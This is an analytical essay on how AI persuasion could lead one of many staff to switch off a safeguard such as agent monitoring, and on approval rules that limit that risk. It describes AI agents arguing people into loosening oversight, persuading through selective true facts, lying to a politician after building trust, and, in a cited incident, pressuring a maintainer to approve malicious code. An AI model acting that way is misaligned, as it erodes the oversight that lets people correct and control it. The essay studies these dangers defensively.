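Findings also differ on who is easiest to persuade. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which the effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy. If that held for safeguards, the AI would have the most influence on the person already closest to loosening one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest among people who initially agreed less, perhaps partly because those who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. Among people initially opposed, 48 per cent supported the proposal after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human.

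None of these studies measured how much individuals differ in how far an AI can move them, which would be the most useful thing to know. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 49 subgroups by things like age and politics. In 45 of them, the AI was more persuasive than the humans by a statistically significant margin, but people within a subgroup may still differ a great deal. One conversation per person isn't enough to measure these differences, since a large shift may reflect a receptive person or just chance. The differences could matter even if the average effect were zero. If individual shifts averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 0.5, the risk for forty holders would again be about 78 per cent.

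### Asking again

An agent that mentions the monitoring whenever it delays a task could easily do so to the same engineer thirty times in a month. If he judges independently each time, the chance that he gives in at least once is 50 per cent. If half of the variation in his judgement came from a settled view and half from his mood and the circumstances, the chance would be about 24 per cent, which is still ten times the risk of asking him once.

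People may also get better at resisting. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* reports that people paired with a model became less persuaded as the experiment went on. They may have learned to recognise its style, or its fluency may have stopped impressing them. If holders react the same way, the thirtieth request is less dangerous than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect.

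A careful holder who asks the AI to justify its advice can prolong the persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned an answer, the model typically added supporting statistics and analysis. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more care, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data, which could overwhelm a user. This resembles the flood of claims that Hackenburg and colleagues found so effective.

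Downes, a critic of the study, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer, in which case the model wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its choice. Accounts also differ on the study's size. Stackpole (2026), in a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 244 consultants. Walsh describes how the model argued, but not how often the consultants gave in. The study doesn't show that current models behave the same way, but Walsh's advice to check facts outside the chat still seems sound. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the monitoring has ever caught anything will learn more from its alarm log than from asking the AI again.

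### Persuasion with true statements only

The AI can persuade a holder without lying, by mentioning only the facts that support switching off the monitoring. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on the decision, three in favour and seven against. A holder who had all ten in mind would refuse. But at two in the morning the holder can think of only two of the seven, and the AI lists the three in favour: the monitoring has added forty minutes to the repair, it has raised several false alarms this week, and customers are waiting. He weighs three reasons against two and switches it off.

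The AI may not have planned the selection either. If the engineer asks how to speed up the repair, a helpful answer will naturally focus on the delay and not on what the monitoring is for.

The holder has also done nothing dishonest. He acted for the common good on the evidence he had, as everyone does in Bostrom and colleagues' model. Screening staff for disloyalty won't identify him, and if the company interviews him afterwards, he will give sensible reasons that hold up when checked.

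A filter that blocked false statements would probably help less than one might hope. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims that persuaders made and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Nobody in the experiments talked with a strictly truthful AI, so the results don't show whether one would persuade just as well. But the number of claims appears to matter more than their accuracy, and an AI connected to a company's logs will usually have plenty of true claims to make.

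### When the AI is right

The examples so far assume that the change is harmful and the AI is wrong to recommend it. But persuasion can also correct a mistake when staff are too cautious. An AI that has read every incident report may find that a safeguard no longer does anything useful. If a single holder is considering a mildly good change (V* = +0.5), raising his estimate by half a standard deviation increases the chance that he makes it from 69 to 84 per cent.

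With forty holders who err independently, there is much less to gain from arguing for good changes, because somebody will almost certainly make them anyway. The company described earlier, with ninety proposals at V* = +2 and ten at V* = −2, carries out all ninety good ones and about six of the bad ones. An AI that argued for every proposal and moved everyone by half a standard deviation would add no good changes and about three bad ones. If it argued just as effectively against the ten bad proposals instead, about two would go ahead. An AI with good judgement could therefore make this company a good deal safer, almost entirely by advising against changes.

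The case for persuasion is stronger when the holders share a mistake. If a frightening incident elsewhere makes all forty underrate a change by three standard deviations, a change with a V* of +1 looks to them like one with a V* of −2. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 60 per cent, and the AI can raise that to 94 per cent. Both probabilities are the same as for the harmful change, and so are the conversations a holder would have, so he can't tell from how convinced he feels whether the change is beneficial or harmful.

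Someone whom an AI has convinced to loosen a safeguard would need to know how often it convinces people of things that are false. Suppose he first thought the change was as likely to be good as bad. If the AI convinces people to support 80 per cent of good changes and 20 per cent of bad ones, being convinced should raise his confidence that the change is good to 80 per cent. If it convinces them to support 80 per cent of both, his confidence should stay at 50 per cent. A company could estimate these rates by having the AI argue for test proposals, some of which the company knows to be harmful. General praise for the AI's intelligence can't replace these estimates, because a cleverer system might convince people more often whether the change is good or bad.

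Short of that, he would want to hear the best case against the change from someone who didn't help make the case for it. He would also want to check some of the AI's main claims himself, and to know whether it had already asked his colleagues and what they said. Thirty-nine refusals would be highly relevant (the next section discusses what to do about them). In the middle of an urgent repair he will probably have none of this. If the delay wouldn't do serious harm, he could get most of it by waiting until morning.

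### Trust built by useful work

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing argues that a capable AI would gain most of its influence by being right so often that trusting it is sensible, rather than by acting like a salesman, whom people know to be wary of. His example is a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI helped to limit the damage. When the AI later falsely claims that a longtime adviser is working against the politician, it uses the same helpful tone in which it has given him a great deal of good advice. A think-tank report and remarks by his chief of staff seem to confirm the claim, but they also trace back to the AI.

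Rushing expects people to have strong incentives to go along with such a system, because it is usually right, their colleagues rely on it, and anyone who insists on checking everything will fall behind those who don't. It may also choose what they read, so they might never see a rebuttal, or might see only an unfair summary of it. He thinks a rival AI might help by exposing the falsehood, but it would have to be in a position to notice, and a person whose two trusted advisers disagree may simply pick one.

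A commenter on the essay was not convinced. He wrote that human technical advisers are also often biased, for instance when they exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this problem. He expected AI advisers to cause roughly the same kind of trouble unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything. He also thought developers would not let their systems say whatever they liked on the biggest questions, and he asked what catastrophic thing an AI would talk people into that human advisers would not.

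Rushing answered that he had much stronger systems in mind, ones that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. He thought human advisers did limited damage because each could reach only a few decision makers, who still did most of the thinking themselves. He gave no example of a single catastrophe, but suggested that many small decisions could add up to one. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such systems. He still objected to calling this persuasion, because the influence comes from the AI's competence and not from special skill at arguing.

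The disagreement over what "persuasive" means has practical consequences. If the danger is salesmanship, a company can train its staff to recognise flattery and attempts to overwhelm them with statistics. That training won't help an engineer who follows a one-line suggestion from an agent that has fixed his last thirty outages. He has good evidence that the agent can repair servers but almost none about whether it is safe to leave unwatched, because its repairs would have gone just as well if it were unsafe.

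The comparison with human advisers is less reassuring for a company where forty people can each loosen a safeguard than for a democracy. A minister who is persuaded by bad advice usually needs a cabinet or a parliament to agree before much happens, but any of the forty can act at once. A moderately trusted AI could therefore do harm at such a company long before it reached the level of trust that Rushing describes, if one of the forty trusted it enough.

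The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human and AI, were strangers with no record of useful work, so the experiments didn't test how familiarity or a good record affects persuasion. The researchers note that messages from people one knows can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against a trusted friend or doctor. A respected colleague may therefore be able to talk an engineer out of a bad idea suggested by an AI. But by the same reasoning, an AI that has worked with the engineer for a year may be more persuasive than the experiments suggest.

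### Evidence from real safeguards

An AI agent has already pressured at least one person who controls a real approval. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test of hacking skills in which an agent, unprompted, pressured the maintainer of a real open-source software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had given the agent internet access and switched off some of its safety filters, and the institute isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

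Mitchell (2026), in the trade publication SecurityBrief UK, reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. One maintainer's refusal is good news, but it is very weak evidence of what the next maintainer would do.

No study discussed here measures whether an AI can persuade staff to loosen a real safeguard. The participants in the experiments had no responsibility for the outcome and mostly no expert knowledge. Engineers may know the system well and fear for their jobs if something goes wrong, which should make them harder to convince. But they may also be tired, behind schedule and used to taking the AI's advice, which should have the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the shift of half a standard deviation is an illustration rather than an estimate.

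A company could measure the effect on its own staff by extending the test proposals described earlier. It would send holders harmful proposals, choosing at random whether each came as a plain request or with an AI arguing for it. It would need about 345 judgements of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in p from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent. Forty holders who each judged one proposal a month would take nearly a year and a half to make that many judgements, and by then the company would probably be using a different AI.

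## What a person who can act alone should do

Suppose one of the forty holders wants to switch off the monitoring, either because an AI persuaded him or because he thought of it himself. Nobody can stop him, so the outcome depends on whether he acts on his opinion. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people in his position. Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same.

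"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways to avoid the curse. The people who can each loosen the safeguard can deliberate together. Each can correct their own estimate of the value of loosening it to allow for the curse. Or, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", each can keep their opinion but leave the decision to the group or to one of its members.

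Deliberation may remove the disagreement if each holder knows something the others don't. But it takes time, and a holder may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information is dangerous to spread. People also still disagree after hearing the same facts. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge, but real colleagues rarely meet those conditions.

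### Leaving the decision to others

People who disagree about a change may still agree on who should decide. The simplest norm is to follow existing laws, customs or procedures where these already keep one person from deciding for everyone. For the engineer, that could be the company's procedure for approving changes. People are used to following such rules, but they may be biased or not cover the case. The same problem can also recur between groups that follow different rules. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country follows its own law, the most permissive country decides. Similarly, if every team in a company wrote its own policy on monitoring, the most permissive team would decide.

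If no suitable institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A more general norm is to call for a majority vote among everyone who could act and to respect the result. If there is no time for a vote, a holder can imagine one and act only if he thinks most of the others would approve. This works fully only if he predicts their views correctly, and he may overestimate how many agree with him. It should still restrain anyone who realises that he is unusually optimistic.

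One norm lets the tallest holder decide. Height has nothing to do with judgement, but the rule picks one person without any discussion, which removes the extra risk that comes from many people each being able to act. It offers no protection if the tallest person judges badly, and Bostrom and colleagues think it very unlikely to gain wide acceptance. Leaving the decision to whoever is first on the on-call rota would work the same way and seem less odd.

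They compare several of these strategies for a group of five people whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The table gives figures calculated from their assumptions. The last column shows the average benefit as a share of what someone who always knew the true value would achieve. For this column, the values of possible changes are also normally distributed, centred on zero, with the same spread as one person's errors.

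| What the five people do | Harmful change (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good change (V* = +1) goes ahead | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on his own estimate | 57.8% | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 71% |
| Each demands a higher estimate before acting | 8.0% | 94.9% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 88% |
| All pool their information and act on the joint estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 91% |

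Even the tallest-decides norm is a large improvement, although it ignores what four of the five people think. Voting does nearly as well as pooling all the information and is much easier to organise. The comparison leaves out the imagined vote, whose value depends on how well people can guess one another's views.

The norms don't specify who should have a vote, and Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. A security engineer may have given up her access to the monitoring switch because she thought nobody should use it. If only people who still have access vote, her opinion no longer counts, and the electorate becomes more favourable to loosening. Customers might also have a claim to be heard, since they bear some of the risk. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, though, five nations vote on a project to cool the planet, but one intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other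 four could reasonably exclude it, because it wants to influence their decision without giving up any freedom of its own.

### Correcting one's own estimate

A person who can't reach the others can still allow for the curse. His decision makes no difference if a colleague is going to switch the monitoring off anyway, so he can consider only the case where nobody else does. In that case, everyone else has considered the change and declined to make it, which is evidence against it. He should act only if the change still looks good after he takes that evidence into account. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar when they work out what the item would be worth if their bid turned out to be the highest.

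Bostrom and colleagues work this out for people who all use the same threshold, T, and act if their estimate is above it. The true values of possible changes follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and so do the errors. At the best threshold, a holder whose estimate is exactly T should be indifferent between acting and not acting:

E(V* | his estimate is T and the other N − 1 estimates are below T) = 0

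To find this average, one gives each possible true value V a weight made up of three factors:

φ(V) × φ(T − V) × F(T − V)^(N − 1)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve and F is again the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The first factor measures how common changes of value V are, the second how likely such a change is to be estimated at T, and the third how likely all the other estimates of it are to fall below T. The best threshold is the T that makes the weighted average of V equal to zero.

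The threshold is zero with one person, 0.54 with two, and 1 with four. In the two-person case, someone whose estimate is 0.54 would expect a true value of 0.27 from that estimate alone, because half of the variation in people's estimates is error. Learning that the colleague's estimate was below 0.54 lowers the expected value to zero.

The same calculation for forty holders gives a threshold of about 2.1. If all forty used it, the risk that somebody makes a harmful change with V* = −2 would fall from 60 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They would lose little, because a good change with V* = +1 would still go ahead more than 99 per cent of the time, and one with V* = +0.5 about 88 per cent of the time. With so many people, somebody will usually be optimistic enough to make a good change even when everyone demands strong evidence.

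Calculating the exact threshold requires knowing how many people are considering the change, how widely their estimates vary, and what rule they follow. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do such calculations, or even express the value of a change as a single number. A person who can loosen the safeguard alone could at least demand much stronger evidence than he would if no one else could loosen it.

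He should be even more cautious if the others act on their own estimates, because their inaction then means they thought the change harmful, rather than just not good enough. The fortieth employee is in this position if he knows that the other thirty-nine each considered the matter independently and said no. In the paper's example, even if his own estimate is an extremely favourable +3, his best guess at the true value should be about −1.5. He learns nothing from the inaction of colleagues who were asleep and never thought about the monitoring.

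The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* extends this reasoning to timing. In its example, ten organisations want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and each must decide whether to make the subject a national political issue now or wait until the science is further along. If each judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten do so is 35 per cent. The essay supposes that if each organisation's own staff and outsiders attacked its reasoning, the error rate might fall from 10 to 3 per cent, which would raise the chance to 74 per cent.

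An organisation that acts long before others would have has some evidence that it is acting too early. The essay recommends asking whether anyone else has already had the idea and, if so, why they haven't acted. An engineer can ask the same about switching off the monitoring. If it has slowed every repair for a year and nobody has switched it off, his colleagues may have a reason he hasn't heard, or they may have been too busy to think about it, so he needs to ask them.

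### How rational people would behave

Rational people might avoid the curse by reasoning from the case in which their own choice is decisive, rather than simply following their own impressions. This is an objection to descriptions of the curse that sometimes imply any large group of well-meaning people will suffer from it. The argument comes from the theory of juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, so a rational juror may vote to convict even though his own evidence points to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can therefore lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the risk of convicting the innocent may even rise with jury size.

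A holder is in the opposite position to a juror. Suppose that fifteen people can each make a change that is as likely to be good as bad. Each judges whether it is good, and is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone who judges it good acts, a harmful change will go ahead unless all fifteen judge it correctly. They will all be right only 1.3 per cent of the time (0.75^15), so a harmful change will go ahead 98.7 per cent of the time.

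A rational person with a favourable impression would notice that his choice matters only if the other fourteen all have unfavourable ones. One of those cancels his own, and each of the remaining thirteen multiplies the odds against the change by three, which makes them about 1.6 million to one. So he stays silent. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody ever acts, and the others' silence is no longer evidence of their impressions. He should then trust his own impression and act, but if everyone does that, the first argument applies again.

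People can escape this circle by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time, at random. With fifteen people, each should do so about 15 per cent of the time. The fact that nobody else has acted is then just enough evidence against acting to leave a person with a favourable impression indifferent between acting and not acting. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, because nobody could improve the expected result by changing only their own behaviour.

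| What the fifteen people do | Harmful change goes ahead | Good change doesn't go ahead | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on a favourable impression | 98.7% | Under 0.1% | 49% |
| Each acts on a favourable impression about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One person decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rationality therefore helps a good deal, but these fifteen rational people still do worse than one of them would do alone. In the earlier example, a higher threshold worked better than leaving the decision to one person, because people could tell strong impressions from weak ones and act only on the strong ones. Here every favourable impression is equally strong, so they can only hold back at random. As the group grows, the 43 per cent settles at about 42, while a majority vote gets steadily more accurate.

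This objection clarifies the original argument but doesn't refute it. Bostrom and colleagues make their claim about groups in which "each agent acts on her own personal judgment", and their formula remains correct for those groups. They also discuss rational correction. The objection applies to the looser claim that good intentions and large numbers are enough to produce the curse. How much it should reassure a company depends on whether its staff reason from the decisive case.

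### Whether people reason this way

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey had groups of three or six people make a decision like a jury's. They varied whether convicting took a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory of strategic voting predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well.

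Firms can also learn to allow for the winner's curse. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms' bidding in federal auctions of oil and gas leases was impressively rational. That result is more encouraging than Thaler's account of construction managers who did no better than students, but an oil company makes many bids with its own money and employs people to work out what to offer. A holder gets no comparable practice with loosening safeguards.

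The closest evidence on approvals inside organisations comes from *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, in which Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments with people playing partners in a venture capital firm. In the first, 140 business students read short descriptions of nine young companies and voted on whether their team should invest in each. Some teams invested if one member voted yes, and the others needed two yes votes. Students voted for an average of 2.86 companies when one vote was enough and 3.89 when two were needed.

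They were therefore more careful when they could act alone. But 2.86 out of nine is still a 32 per cent chance of approving any one company. If the five members of a typical team voted independently at that rate, the team would invest 85 per cent of the time. When Piezunka and Schilke combined the actual votes from two of the experiments, they found no statistically significant difference in the number of investments under the two rules. They conclude that individual caution can largely cancel the effect of an easier rule, but with only fifty teams they could have missed a sizeable difference.

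In another experiment, Piezunka and Schilke compared groups of three and six. In theory, people in the larger group should be more cautious, but the researchers found no clear effect of size. They suggest that the difference may have been too small for people to notice. Bazerman and Samuelson found a similar result in auctions with up to 26 bidders.

A simple exercise made people somewhat more careful. Before voting under the one-vote rule, some participants wrote a short essay in which they imagined that the team had invested only because of their vote. They had to say how many people must have voted yes, what this suggested about the company, and whether their vote now looked like a good choice. They approved 3.45 companies on average, compared with 3.84 among people who wrote about something else. A company could put the same three questions on the screen where a holder switches off the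 monitoring. The questions take a minute to answer, but a reduction of a tenth would do little to lower a 60 per cent risk.

People learn much more easily from refusals they can see than from refusals they must imagine. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which a participant voted red or blue alongside two computers. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, and given how the computers voted, blue was then the better choice. Most participants missed this when everyone voted at the same time, but most chose correctly when they saw the computers' votes first, even though their vote still mattered only if the computers disagreed.

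*Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) explains such mistakes as a failure to see what a hypothetical situation implies. In its model, people treat whether their choice decides the outcome as unrelated to the facts they are trying to judge, and the same misunderstanding produces the winner's curse. A company can apply this by showing earlier refusals to the next person who considers the change. A log entry recording that six colleagues looked at the monitoring this week and left it on would probably help more than a training course on how to reason when one's choice is decisive.

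*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse. The 1,518 participants included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, as well as members of the public who played games for money. The members of each group shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could impose an event on the others. People often did so when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

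A second tendency worked against this. People disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back even when acting seemed desirable. Overall they still acted too often, but the fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Forty holders are more than a few, and a holder who thinks nobody will trace the decision to him has less to fear.

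Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of these games. A prize was in box A or box B, and the group opened A unless at least one member chose B. Each member received a private hint that was between 51 and 100 per cent reliable. The simulation approximates the data by assuming that people in groups of three required a hint about 76 per cent reliable before choosing B, which is close to the best threshold. For groups of forty, it assumes a threshold of about 77 per cent, although the best is about 96. These figures are a modeller's summary of someone else's experiment, but like the other studies, they suggest that people hardly adjust to the size of the group.

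### When some people don't comply

A norm has its full effect only if everyone follows it. Suppose thirty-six of the forty holders never switch off the monitoring on their own authority, while the other four act on their own estimates. With V* = −2, the risk that at least one of the four switches it off is 9 per cent. If an AI moves those four half a standard deviation towards loosening, the risk rises to 24 per cent. That is much lower than the 60 per cent risk when all forty ignore the norm, but a tenth of the holders can still undo a good part of the benefit of the others' restraint.

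The four may also be the wrong people to have as exceptions, because someone who thinks a rule is foolish in general may be more willing than others to break it tonight. Even among people who accept the norm, whoever most overestimates the benefit has the strongest reason to think the norm wasn't meant for a case like his. Suppose all forty say they accept the norm, and comply unless their estimate is above 1, when they treat the situation as an exception. The risk is then 5 per cent, rising to 22 per cent if an AI moves everyone by half a standard deviation.

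One of Piezunka and Schilke's experiments suggests how easily this could happen. They told 99 executives that they knew more than their teammates about some companies and less about others. The executives were more careful when a single vote was enough, but only with companies they thought they knew less about. An AI that shows an engineer a log his colleagues haven't seen gives him the impression that he knows more than they do. He may well know something they don't, but the AI could show each of the other thirty-nine a different log and give them the same impression.

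An AI could also defeat some of these norms more easily than others. An imagined vote is the easiest to influence, because the holder relies on his beliefs about his colleagues. The AI could truthfully tell him that three of them support the change, and he might not think to ask about the other thirty-six. A real vote removes that opportunity and would take a much larger shift to corrupt. If the AI moved all forty holders' estimates half a standard deviation towards approval, each would still have only a 6.7 per cent chance of approving a change with V* = −2, and a majority would almost never approve it.

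A vote still fails if the AI gives everyone the same sufficiently persuasive argument. If it moved all forty people by two standard deviations, each would be as likely to approve the change as to refuse it. Deliberation should expose an error that only one person has made, but if everybody has read the same AI summary, discussion may just make them more confident in it. Letting the person on the rota decide keeps the risk at 2.3 per cent, or 6.7 per cent if the AI has moved that person by half a standard deviation. The rest of the staff can then talk to the AI without affecting the outcome, as long as they leave the decision to that person.

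### Treating a convincing case as a reason to ask

A holder who knows all this might make it a personal rule to treat an unusually convincing case for loosening a safeguard as a reason to consult somebody before acting. This seems backwards at first, because good arguments are normally evidence for their conclusions. In the paper's example, a higher estimate is always a better reason to act, and one of forty holders with an estimate of 4 is far above the threshold of 2.1.

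That result depends on errors following a normal curve. If gross mistakes are more common than the curve predicts, an extreme estimate is more likely to come from such a mistake than from an extremely good change. With errors that follow the t distribution discussed earlier, the best guess at the true value first rises with the estimate, then falls back towards zero. A moderately high estimate can therefore justify more confidence in a change than an extremely high one.

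Consulting even one colleague can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each holder who favours the change asks another holder, chosen at random, and acts only if that person agrees. If their errors are independent, the risk at V* = −2 falls from 60 to about 2 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the colleague agrees with a mistaken holder 18 per cent of the time instead of 2.3 per cent, so the check is much weaker. It is weaker still if the holder picks someone who usually agrees with them.

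To keep their errors as independent as possible, he can first tell the colleague the facts, such as what the agent is doing and what the monitoring covers, and ask what she would do. He can show her the AI's argument after she answers. If she sees the argument first, she may rely on the same one-sided list of reasons that convinced him. But he shouldn't withhold it altogether, because if it is sound, it may contain a fact she needs.

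When the case for a change is sound, consulting a colleague mostly adds delay. In the company described earlier, the forty holders carry out ninety good changes and about six bad ones. If they consulted a colleague before each change, they would hold about sixteen consultations for every bad change this might prevent. At ten minutes each, that is two hours and forty minutes. The delay is worth accepting if the bad change would have let an agent delete customers' records, but it may be too long if the company only risks losing a few lines of a log. The colleague would also wrongly refuse some good changes, about two of the ninety if each holder asked once and nobody else took the idea up.

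Applying the rule only to unusually convincing arguments would reduce the number of consultations, but people may not notice when an argument is unusually convincing. Rushing's example of an AI that people trust because it is usually right involves no such argument. A rule that applies whenever an AI recommended the change or helped to make the case for it would be easier to follow, because an engineer can check that at two in the morning without judging his own state of mind. But if he uses an AI for nearly everything, the rule will apply to nearly everything, and he will probably start to skip it.

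In a real emergency, he may reasonably decide that he can't wait. But first he should compare acting now with the other things he can do alone, not only with doing nothing. He could pause the agent and continue the repair by hand, or switch off only the monitoring check that causes the delay. Either would give him time to wake a colleague, and if she agrees with him, he has lost little by asking.

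## Requiring several people to agree

If engineers can choose whether to consult a colleague before switching off the monitoring, the one who most needs a second opinion may be the least inclined to ask for one. A company can instead require several people to approve any loosening of a safeguard before it takes effect. But "two people must agree" can mean that the proposer needs the support of any one colleague, or that two particular people must both approve. In the running example, a harmful change is more than four hundred times as likely to get through under the first rule as under the second.

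The table compares seven rules. A named panel is a fixed set of people whose agreement the rule requires, rather than colleagues the proposer chooses. The calculations assume that every proposal reaches the panel, that approvers judge as carefully as they would if deciding alone, and that their errors are independent except where the table gives a correlation.

| Who must agree | Harmful change (V* = −2) goes ahead | Same change, after an AI moves everyone half a standard deviation towards it | Same change, no AI, errors correlated at 0.5 | Good change (V* = +1) goes ahead |
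|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of forty | 60% | 94% | 27% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two of forty | 23% | 76% | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| One named person | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Two named people | 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Two of a named three | 0.15% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 93% |
| Three of a named five | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.6% | 97% |
| All of a named five | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.03% | 42% |

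### Who chooses the second approver

Letting any two of forty people approve a change is ten times as risky as leaving the decision to one named person. Forty people form 780 possible pairs, and one pair in which both people misjudge the change is enough to approve a bad one. Requiring two named people to agree reduces the number of pairs to one.

The risk grows with the number of people eligible to approve, even if the number of signatures required stays the same. If two signatures are enough, the risk is 0.05 per cent with two eligible people, 0.5 per cent with five, 2.1 per cent with ten and 23 per cent with forty. A company therefore weakens the rule when it adds names to the list so that somebody is always available.

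Requiring a second person to agree gives much less protection if the proposer can keep asking until someone does. Suppose an engineer already favours a harmful change. If the company assigns him a colleague at random, the chance that she agrees is 2.3 per cent. If he can ask all thirty-nine colleagues in turn until one agrees, the chance of approval is 59 per cent, or 93 per cent once an AI has moved everyone half a standard deviation towards agreeing. He needn't be acting in bad faith, and may just ask the people he gets on with or whoever answered quickly last time. An AI that helps him draft the request may also suggest whom to send it to.

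Drawing the second approver at random is a reasonable compromise for a company that can't keep a panel on call. If each of the forty may propose the change once, the risk is about 2 per cent, as with the voluntary consultations described earlier, and rises to about 15 per cent after the AI's shift. Good changes with V* = +1 would almost always go ahead, because so many people would propose them. A refusal has to use up the engineer's one proposal, though, because an engineer who could cancel the request and draw again could keep asking colleagues until one agreed.

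### What stricter rules cost

Joint approval also stops good changes. If a change has V* = +1, one named person approves it 84 per cent of the time, two named people both approve it 71 per cent of the time, and five named people all approve it 42 per cent of the time. Any one of the five can block the change, which is the curse in reverse. A later section discusses people who block good changes.

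Requiring three of five named people to agree stops more harmful changes and lets more good ones through than leaving the decision to one named person. However, it takes five people's time instead of one's.

The losses are smaller when the good changes are clearly good. With two named approvers, the company described earlier would carry out 86 of its ninety good changes (V* = +2) and almost none of its ten bad ones, instead of all ninety good ones and about six bad ones. Requiring five named approvers to agree would reduce the good changes to 80 without noticeably reducing harm any further. Most of the good changes a strict panel rejects are therefore of modest value, though a modest improvement to a repair can still matter a great deal to the customers waiting for it.

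### How many should have to agree

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general theory for people who want the same thing but judge imperfectly. A polyarchy, in their terms, accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. A hierarchy passes a project upwards and accepts it only if every level approves. In a committee, all n members judge the project, and it needs at least k approvals. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the committee accepts with probability

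h = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The committee rows of the table apply this formula to different values of n, k and p.

To find the best k, let p₁ be the probability that a member approves a good project and p₂ the probability that he approves a bad one. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the project is good by p₁/p₂, and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is less than one. The committee should accept if the votes together outweigh β, which is the expected loss from accepting bad projects divided by the expected gain from accepting good ones. The best k is the smallest number of yes votes for which

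(p₁/p₂)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^(n − k) ≥ β

Suppose each member of a five-person panel approves 84 per cent of good changes and 16 per cent of harmful ones. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that a change is good by 5.3, and each no vote divides them by 5.3. If half of all proposals are harmful, the company should require three yes votes when the harm from a bad change is up to 5.3 times the benefit of a good one, four when it is between 5.3 and about 150 times, and all five when it is greater. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, these limits rise to about 48 and 1,300.

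A company may therefore want different thresholds for different safeguards. Editing a system prompt is usually easy to reverse, so agreement from three of five people may be enough. Copying a model's weights to a less protected machine could do irreversible harm, and the loss could plausibly be 150 times the gain.

Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should grow more slowly than the committee. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, the committee should require one more approval for every two members added. In that case, the best rule also moves closer to a simple majority as members' judgment improves. A company that has required four approvals out of five because its staff are inexperienced might reasonably require only three as they improve.

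If all of a named five must agree, the company can ask them all at once or one after another. In the model, asking one after another and stopping at the first refusal takes an average of 1.02 judgements for a harmful change with V* = −2 and 3.6 for a good one with V* = +1. Asking all five at once always takes five judgements, but it gets an answer sooner. For an urgent repair, the delay probably matters more than the approvers' time. Asking in turn also lets the second approver know that the first has said yes, a drawback the model leaves out.

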